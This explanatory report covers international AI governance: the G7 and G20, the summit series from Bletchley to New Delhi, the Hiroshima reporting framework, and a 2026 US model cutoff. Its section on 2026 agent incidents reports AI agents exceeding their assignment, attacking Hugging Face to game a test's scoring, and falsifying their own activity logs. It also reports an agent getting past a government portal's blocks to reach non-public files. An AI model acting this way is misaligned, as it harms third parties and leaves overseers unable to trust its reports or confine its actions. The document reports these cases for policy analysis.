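# International alliances and AI safety: the G7, the G20 and the record of summit commitments

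## The forums and what their declarations commit governments to

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are informal forums where government leaders meet once a year to agree common positions, at first on the economy and now on almost any subject. Since 2023 both have issued texts on artificial intelligence, as have the United Nations and a separate series of AI summits. Many of these texts cover growth, skills and access to the technology, while others cover the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems of the time. Neither the G7 nor the G20 can compel a government or a company to do anything, so the worth of a promise made there depends on who took part and what kind of text they agreed.

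### Who belongs

The members of the G7 are the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The European Union attends every summit, but it does not count as one of the seven and never chairs the group (Malay Mail, 2026). Six of the countries first met in 1975 at Rambouillet in France, after the oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia took part from the late 1990s until 2014, when the others excluded it over its seizure of Crimea. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the seven economies made up about 45 percent of world output in 2025.

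The G7's limited membership matters a good deal for AI. China is outside the group, and its companies are the main rivals of the American developers. India, Brazil and all of Africa are also outside, as are Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories make most of the advanced processors and memory chips that AI runs on. A host can partly make up for this by inviting guests, as Canada did for its 2025 summit with India, Brazil, South Korea, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and four other countries, but guests can't veto the text as members can.

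The G20 includes the G7 countries and twelve others: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Türkiye. The European Union and the African Union are also full members. The group began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and its leaders have met since 2008. Australia's foreign ministry says the members account for 85 percent of world output and around 80 percent of world population. Most smaller states have no seat except through one of the two unions, and some with large ambitions in AI, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, have none.

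G20 membership is also not fully settled. In December 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced in *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025) that his government would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting during the US year as chair, and that Poland would take part. *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that South Africa was still not on the guest list at the end of October for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The G20 has no charter, so South Africa had no rule to invoke and nobody to appeal to.

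### How a text comes about

The chair of both the G7 and the G20 passes to a different country each year. Neither group has a secretariat, so the chair sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and supplies the staff. France chaired the G7 in 2026. The United States takes over in 2027, directly after chairing the G20, so it will set the agenda of one of the groups for two years running. Rubio used this power to cut the 2026 G20 to four working groups and three themes, among them "removing regulatory burdens" and new technology. The G20 maintains some continuity through the troika, in which the previous, current and next chairs prepare the year together, according to the South African think tank SAIIA. The previous chair in 2026 was South Africa.

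Most of the negotiation happens before the leaders arrive. Each leader has a personal envoy, known as a sherpa, and the sherpas meet through the year to settle the final declaration, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). Ministers for finance, trade or technology hold separate meetings and may issue their own texts.

The forums adopt texts by consensus rather than by vote, so any one government can keep a sentence out by objecting to it. After the G20's technology ministers met in September 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters that "we had all 20 countries agree, and it was an enormous amount of work" (IANS, 2026). In the same week, China accepted only part of the G20 finance ministers' statement, objecting to language on trade imbalances and debt (MLex, *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade*,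 2026).

Members who expect a veto often drop the subject. According to one assessment that the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto collected after the G7's June 2026 summit in Évian, France, the leaders achieved a degree of unity, but only by not discussing climate change and free trade. An omission from a communiqué is therefore poor evidence that governments think a matter unimportant, since it may only mean that one of them would not have signed.

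### Kinds of text and their legal force

Only a treaty creates legal duties. A government signs it, ratifies it by its own constitutional procedure, and must fulfil its obligations to the other parties once the treaty enters into force. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, calls its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, so it is not yet in force. It also lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will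 apply the convention's obligations to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Because private companies build most frontier AI, much of the treaty's effect will depend on that choice.

A leaders' declaration is a text that all the leaders at a summit agree to. It carries political weight but has no legal force. One example is the G7 Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity, from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The French Foreign Ministry's list of what the leaders agreed at Évian includes "statements", "declarations" and "calls", but the difference in title makes no legal difference.

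Ministers can agree a text in the same way, but it carries less authority because a president or prime minister may decline to adopt it. The G20 (2026) Innovation Ministerial Statement, from Chapel Hill, North Carolina, is one such declaration.

A chair's statement is weaker still, because the host alone issues it, often because the members could not agree a joint text. The difference is easy to miss in South Africa's summary of the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), issued in Cape Town. Most of its sentences report what "the meeting" noted or encouraged, but the passage on Africa switches to "We will promote access to computing power in African countries". This reads like a joint promise, though it is the chair's own wording. The American chair has also issued a chair's statement, from the trade ministers' meeting in Milwaukee, which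 the G20 Research Group's *Road to the 2026 Miami Summit* (2026) lists next to separate ministers' statements on food and on forced labour.

Companies also make commitments, the best known of which are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Such commitments are public but voluntary. A company faces no legal penalty for breaking them, and it can rewrite its own policies under them without asking the governments that welcomed them.

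When a text has no legal force, its verbs are the best guide to how much a government has promised. At Chapel Hill the ministers "recognize" a long list of things, which commits them to nothing. They "aim to" build national policy frameworks in line with a shared set of principles. In a few places they "will pursue practical measures", mainly to spread AI through public services. The statement sets no deadline, names no sum of money and gives nobody the job of checking, so a government could do very little and still plausibly claim to have kept its word.

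### What leaders mean by frontier risk

Two dangers recur in diplomatic texts on frontier AI. The first is misuse, in which a model gives someone who already intends harm skills they would otherwise lack. Governments worry most about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons, where expertise has long been one of the barriers. France made this argument when it brought frontier AI before the UN Security Council in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France claimed that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in all three fields.

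Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is a different problem because it can happen without anyone intending harm. It can begin on a developer's own computers before any customer has used the model, so limits on who may buy or download the system do not address it. Testing, monitoring and a reliable way to shut the system down might help.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to assess the evidence without prescribing policy. Forty experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, wrote the panel's first product, its *Preliminary Report* (2026). Rudaw, an Iraqi Kurdish news outlet, quotes the report's finding that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", along with its remark that evidence of such cases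 is accumulating. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools.) The finding does not quantify the danger, but it does mean that if a government asks a developer for proof of control, nobody yet knows how to supply it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Two incidents involving agents built by the American company OpenAI turned loss of control over AI from a hypothesis in expert reports into a foreign policy issue.

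In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models with tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days. Many of the agents had received unsolvable tasks by mistake. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, hoping to pass it anyway, and that they took part despite recognising that this was outside their assignment.

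The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own activity. They succeeded in parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. This is relevant to anyone who hopes to police an agreement by reading developers' logs. METR openly acknowledges that its account has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and there was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The broad outline does not seem to be in dispute.

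The other incident happened earlier, on 18 June, but became public later. An OpenAI research team had set an internal model to gather information from the internet about public spending on medicines. A statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked the model, but it got past the blocks and into files that were not public. Anthony Albanese described the incident in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), held in New York during the UN's September meetings. He said that no personal information appeared to have leaked, though the investigation was continuing. He was angrier about how OpenAI had notified Australia, which it first did on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, in an email to a public mailbox. Albanese complained directly to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set up a taskforce to review the government's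 response.

The Medicare case looks minor as a data breach, but it was diplomatically awkward because a company had let a system loose on the government of an allied country, and no agreed procedure existed for telling the victim. A day after the disclosure, Albanese urged the General Assembly to put differences aside and deal with AI jointly, as The Queenslander's *'Only do it together'* (2026) reported. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in that debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The incidents cannot account for all of that rise, since many speakers were concerned with access and development, and mentioning AI in a speech does not commit a government to anything. But the incidents gave ministers who wanted to discuss loss of control an example to cite.

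### A shifting setting

This diplomacy takes place while the United States and China compete with each other. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it relaxed some of the limits in 2025. Meanwhile, Chinese developers have released several capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was the one that got foreign governments' attention. No government can recall such a model once it is released, and American companies' promises to guard their own systems don't restrict its use. The two powers still talk, and in July 2026 Igor Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for its president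 to meet China's.

American allies have grown less sure of their own position. John Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, describes two shocks before the Évian summit. One was the release of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, which exposed weaknesses in the cyber defences of every G7 member. The other was an order from President Trump, a few days before the leaders met, that barred people connected to other countries, including G7 members, from using the newest American models. Kirton favours closer G7 cooperation and gives no source for what the leaders felt, but the order he describes shows that an ally can lose a tool it relies on through a decision it had no part in. He also notes that all seven governments want to keep China from winning the race, which limits how far the dispute is likely to go.

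Governments and their advisers disagree about where to go from here, and six views dominate the argument.

- The G7 should lead, because a few allied democracies that include the United States can agree faster and in more detail than a larger group.
- Every country should have a say, through the United Nations and a G20 of the kind that met until 2025, since all of them will live with the results.
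- The US government's position in 2026 is that nations should govern AI under their own laws, and that new international bodies would slow innovation and erode sovereignty.
- Others hold that the United States and China must reach an understanding first, because no limit will last if either of them ignores it.
- States and companies that are ready to act should form a coalition now and let the rest join later.
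- Voluntary promises will not do, on the last view, and governments should agree binding red lines: uses or behaviours of AI that they never allow, whatever the benefit.

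## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Unlike the G7 and the G20, the AI summits have no fixed membership. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Each host chooses the theme and the guests, and governments decide whether to endorse a text with no legal force.

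The table compares what governments and companies signed. It uses official copies of the governments' texts. The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and Australia's Department of Industry collected the Seoul texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) posted the Paris statement, and the Embassy of India in Belgrade posted the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The companies' promises come from the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

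| Text | Who signed | Notable absences | Wording on severe risk | Promises with a date or an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | None among the leading AI powers | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US | China | None; a "broad range of risks" | None |
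| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China, which attended | Severe risks from help with chemical or biological weapons and from AI that evades human oversight | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Most Chinese developers | Thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" | A published safety framework from each company by the Paris summit |
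| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries at first, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China | US and UK | None; risks to "information integrity" | A public interest AI platform, run by its founding members; an energy observatory with the International Energy Agency |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, China and the UK | None among the leading AI powers | None | None |

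### Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Declaration contains the strongest language on AI risk of any summit text that both the United States and China have signed. Its signatories accepted that frontier models could do catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They named misuse and "unintended issues of control" as causes, and these are still the two dangers that diplomats discuss.

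The governments were much vaguer about what to do. They said they would build up shared evidence and develop domestic policies, which might differ by country. They assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and a number of Western AI companies. China was not there. The same ten countries, which are the G7 plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore, later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul along with the EU. Even when the summits were most ambitious about including China, the more practical work took place among the United States and its partners. That work did not go smoothly either. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their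 models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide access.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bletchley also produced a scientific report, which has outlasted most of the summit's other plans. The British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the project became the International AI Safety Report.

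The latest edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appeared on 3 February, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The United States did not nominate anyone, though China did.

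The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers what general-purpose AI can do and what risks are emerging, but makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, 2026). One of its main findings is that capabilities kept improving rapidly, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation (press release carried by AAP, 2026).

The report gives governments that disagree about policy a common set of facts, and Chinese participation makes it harder to dismiss as a Western project. But no government has to act on it. The 2026 edition also came out before that summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, so its coverage of loss of control is already out of date. Bengio now also co-leads the UN's scientific panel, which has a mandate from the whole General Assembly rather than from the countries that attended the Bletchley summit.

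### What governments promised in Seoul

The Seoul leaders' declaration is short and contains little about danger. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", so the agenda began to broaden in Seoul, not in Paris as people often assume. They backed the code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and took note of the companies' new commitments.

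An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, set out an ambition to link government testing bodies in an international network. The members might share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests together. The network was later launched as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

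Ministers from a larger group went further the next day. They recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers described this problem well two years before the incidents with OpenAI's agents, when most governments regarded it as hypothetical.

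The ministers then promised to work on thresholds, meaning levels of risk or specific capabilities beyond which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. One such capability might be guiding an untrained person through making a nerve agent. If governments agreed on the thresholds, a company in one country and a regulator in another would at least be measuring the same thing.

The ministers signed a plan to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They named no country or institution to draft the proposals. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, overstated the plan by presenting it as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The word "threshold" does not appear in the Paris statement or the New Delhi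 Declaration.

Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had said that companies would decide the point beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out together where risks became severe. The governments never agreed on that threshold at the summits, so the companies had no common official standard for setting their own limits.

### What companies promised in Seoul

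The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most specific text of the whole series. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how it would carry out the following steps:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The company should explain how it chose them and give concrete examples, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.
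3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or by protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft.
4. Set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line.
5. If no safeguard can achieve that, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

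The companies also promised to keep improving their methods and to assign staff and money to the work. They would tell the public how they were carrying it out, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the benefit. Governments could receive the more sensitive details. Each company would explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped check its work.

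The fifth step is remarkable on its face because rival companies publicly accepted that they might have to give up a product. But its force depends entirely on the second and fourth steps, in which each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model exceeds them. Home governments can advise on the thresholds, but only "as appropriate". The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold that was about to stop a release and still comply with the text, if it explained why.

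The commitments also leave a less obvious gap because they cover only frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. A model that could help make a weapon falls out of scope once better models exist, although it is just as dangerous as before. This matters most for open-weight models from developers slightly behind the leaders.

The original list had sixteen names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese frontier company on it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out. DeepSeek was not on the list. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

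Supporters treated the commitments as a first stage, to be followed by government action. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed them as an important step but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for domestic regulation.

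### The refusals in Paris

Both Seoul deadlines fell due at the Paris summit. France, with India as co-chair, renamed the event the AI Action Summit and broadened it to cover jobs, energy and access to AI. The final statement (a different text from the Paris Call of November 2026) gave one short paragraph to trust and safety, which commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised continued work on risks to information integrity. The statement did not mention weapons or AI that evades human control.

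China, India and most of Europe signed. The number of signatory countries later rose to 61, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

Their reasons were almost opposite. A British government spokesperson said that London agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Taken at face value, Britain's objection was that the statement said too little. This has some basis, since the text contains little on misuse. However, Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces a copy with a note restricting the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain had started the series on those terms.

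The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and it seems likely that it objected to the text's support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and its language on inclusion, sustainability and gender equality at least as much as to the little it said about safety. Vice President JD Vance argued in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios (2026), summed up Vance's aim as moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios later attacked the UN dialogue by name and dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions".

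### New Delhi

The United Kingdom and the United States, the two earlier absentees, both endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit. The official list of endorsers also includes China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. An early news report, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), listed 86 countries and two organisations. In late March, *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the Indian government's magazine, put the total at 91 in all, presumably because some governments joined late.

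The American endorsement looks odd next to Kratsios's statement at the same summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI," but the text contains nothing the United States had to refuse. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and the signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects that others may choose to join. The text covers seven themes, including skills, science and energy efficiency, and sets no deadlines. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while it opposes formal global structures, and the text fits that reading well.

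The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. One sentence seems to be a weaker version of one from Bletchley. In 2023 governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks, while in New Delhi they agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". A planned "AI Safety Commons" was also renamed, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). It appears in the declaration as the "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

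Companies made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reported that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed them, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. According to *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, the companies would publish by the next summit anonymised figures on how people use AI, and would improve the testing of their models in different languages and cultural settings. They are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, the OECD's questionnaire on the G7 code.

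None of this resembles the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model, but it still has value. Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* (2026) calls the language pledge "a massive step forward" because current models do not work equally well across the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The pledge is also somewhat relevant to safety, since safeguards that a company has tested mainly in English can fail in other languages.

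### A retreat, or the price of a wider membership

The sequence can be seen as a retreat. Over little more than two years AI became far more capable, while the summits' statements went from describing its dangers as "catastrophic" to not mentioning them. The governments' work on thresholds disappeared without any public decision to drop it. Kratsios welcomed the progression from safety to action to impact but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic, and he complained that too many international forums still had an atmosphere of fear. So the American government was pushing for the change and wanted it to go further.

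The more charitable reading is that a summit for 87 countries has to address what those countries care about. Most of these countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and many worry more about being left without the technology than about losing control of it. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, told NBC News that it was good for the world if people stopped seeing AI as merely a race between the United States and China (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). A broad meeting that both powers attend, even to discuss easy subjects, may also prove useful when a harder one comes up.

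Wider membership can't be the whole explanation. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the Seoul ministers' text, which included passages on weapons and on AI that evades oversight, so developing countries were evidently willing to discuss severe risk and development together. American opposition doesn't fully account for the change either, because the Paris statement already barely mentioned severe risk and the United States never signed it (although the drafters may have softened it in the hope that Washington would). The hosts in Paris and New Delhi both wanted a summit about using AI, and their choice of subject probably mattered as much as the wider membership.

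The real loss when the summits' language changed was a regular, scheduled occasion on which ministers had to show what they had done about thresholds. No government escaped an obligation, because the Bletchley and Seoul texts imposed no duties. Research on severe risks also continued in the safety report, the testing network and, later, the UN panel.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The second priority restores the word "safe" to the agenda, but it refers to the use of AI, which is a narrower subject than its development.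 Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of the preparations. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo.

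## The case for leading through the G7

The focus of the AI summits changed with nearly every host, while the G7 kept one project on advanced AI going under four successive chairs. Supporters of the G7 see this as a sign that a small group of allies is the best place to deal with frontier AI. They also have to account for June 2026, when one member cut off the others' access to two of the world's most capable models three days before the leaders met.

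### Why a small group of allies

Most frontier developers outside China have their headquarters in a G7 country. Six of the seven members belong to NATO, and Japan has a defence treaty with the United States, so their security services already exchange information about cyberattacks and weapons. If one of them learns that a new model can hack into power stations, it can warn the others without warning a rival. Seven governments and the EU can also agree on a text sooner than the whole United Nations.

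France stresses shared political values. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), held at the end of the Évian summit, the French president described the G7's "DNA" as "liberal democracies with developed economies". He wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten France's cybersecurity. But he added, presumably with Washington in mind, that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies".

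Japan started the G7's work on advanced AI and would like that work to stay in the G7. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has spoken of the "serious risks posed by frontier AI" and of working with both like-minded and developing countries. Japan also has some national interest in keeping the work in the G7. Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, points out that countries would have to compete again over who designs and leads a new international body, whereas Japan can bring its existing framework to the G7 unchanged.

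Kirton, of the G7 Research Group, appeals to self-interest, including America's. He argues that the United States can't secure its own networks or stay ahead of China without its allies' help, and that its companies would rather follow one set of rules than eight. He also cites his group's figure of 74 percent for members' compliance with their AI and quantum commitments. Another G7 Research Group text adds that the alternatives have done little, since only five of the 195 commitments from the G20's 2025 summit in Johannesburg concerned AI. However, the United States stayed away from that summit, so the count is weak evidence of what a full G20 could do.

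### The Hiroshima AI Process

The work began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The leaders announced a working group on generative AI, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts. Its agenda included disinformation and responsible use, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. By the end of October the G7 had agreed eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that explains them in more detail for developers. This took about five months and was finished well before the companies made their promises in Seoul.

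The code covers the full life of an AI system. Developers should test for risks before release and watch for misuse afterwards. They should also publish what a system can and cannot do, share information about incidents with governments and each other, protect the system from thieves and disloyal staff, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The dangers listed include weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models, so the G7 had put one form of loss of control into writing in 2023. Under the code, developers should not build or deploy systems with unacceptable risks, but each company decides what is unacceptable. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code has no provision for companies to set thresholds in advance.

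At first there was no common way for a company to show that it followed the code. The G7 worked on one while Italy and then Canada held the chair, and the result, the Hiroshima reporting framework, formally opened in February 2025. It is a questionnaire. The first version had seven parts, on these subjects:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and keeps information secure
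- what it tells the public about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it pays for
- what it does for wider human interests, such as health or education

Participation is voluntary. Organisations write their own answers, and the OECD publishes them on its website without auditing them.

Nineteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered the framework's questions in April 2025. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published answers from 31 organisations to version 2.0 of the framework. Akinai notes that seven respondents were Japanese in both rounds, so all the net growth came from other countries. The total is a poor measure of how well the framework covers frontier AI, because it includes companies such as the telecoms group NTT, whose models are not among the most capable.

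A developer answering the question about testing before release might say that it uses red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave, and that it brings in outside experts for some subjects. Readers can then see which methods the company uses, notice what it leaves out and compare the reply with a competitor's. This is useful to a bank choosing a supplier, or to a government with no testing body of its own. But the reply doesn't show how any particular model performed, whether a bad result has ever delayed a release, or whether staff follow the procedure when short of time.

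In OpenAI's agent incident of July 2026, for example, even a completely honest account of the company's general testing methods would probably not have revealed the unsolvable tasks or the agents' ability to exchange messages. The answers are also updated slowly. The two published rounds were eighteen months apart, and developers replaced their leading models more than once in that time.

The framework has still done better than the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, which no one was assigned to draft. The OECD had a defined task, and each new G7 chair inherited a framework that already worked. Countries outside the G7 can support the process through its Friends Group, which Akinai puts at 69 countries plus the EU in August 2026. He warns that adding members will not by itself produce more reports. Joining commits a government to the spirit of the process, but developers decide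 whether to report.

### The turn to adoption at Kananaskis

While officials built the questionnaire, the leaders lost interest in risk. Their statement at Kananaskis in June 2025, *AI for Prosperity*, is mostly about getting governments and small firms to use AI. The text published by Canada's Prime Minister sets up a G7 AI Network to plan how to expand successful projects and to build a catalogue of AI tools for members to share. Canada also launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge", with "Rapid Solution Labs" to solve problems public bodies have in adopting AI, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's copy of the statement.

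Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* described this as part of a "broader retreat on governance", while models were improving quickly. The G7's digital ministers kept to the same course in Montreal that December, where their declaration presented their shared priorities as "economic competitiveness and prosperity" (G7, 2025). Members also spent money on this agenda. *G7 France*, a book about the Évian summit, mentions an EU initiative that aims to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI and a €24 million French fund to guarantee AI investments by small firms.

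So the continuity that supporters praise existed mainly among officials. They kept the Hiroshima process going through a year when the leaders had other priorities, but they couldn't make the leaders discuss severe risks.

Security returned to the agenda under France. In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the digital ministers made secure AI the first of four priorities. They recognised that criminals and other malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and for "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities" (G7, 2026). They also mentioned design flaws, but not loss of control. The ministers praised the revised reporting framework and promised talks, involving the OECD and members of the international network of testing bodies, on making risk assessments easier to compare. This is a more modest version of the job the Seoul ministers left unfinished. If two companies define "high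 risk" differently, governments could at least learn how their scales relate, even if nobody tells either company where it must stop.

### How two models disappeared in June 2026

Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 9 June, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). They were the most powerful models the company had released. Mythos was especially good at finding software flaws, which helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them.

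On 12 June the US government, citing an unspecified national security concern, ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all non-Americans, inside or outside the United States. The order forced Anthropic to suspend access for every customer, Americans included, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), an Associated Press report. Presumably the company could not quickly check each user's nationality. The models went offline worldwide without advance notice (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026).

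Kirton calls this an executive order, but he seems to be merging two events. President Trump had signed an executive order on the oversight of advanced AI at the start of June. The June withdrawal happened because the Commerce Department used export controls, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The allies had no warning and no way to appeal. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to Évian that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that Europe, Canada or other countries could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. A hospital or bank that had started relying on Fable 5 that week would have lost access whether or not its government was an American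 ally.

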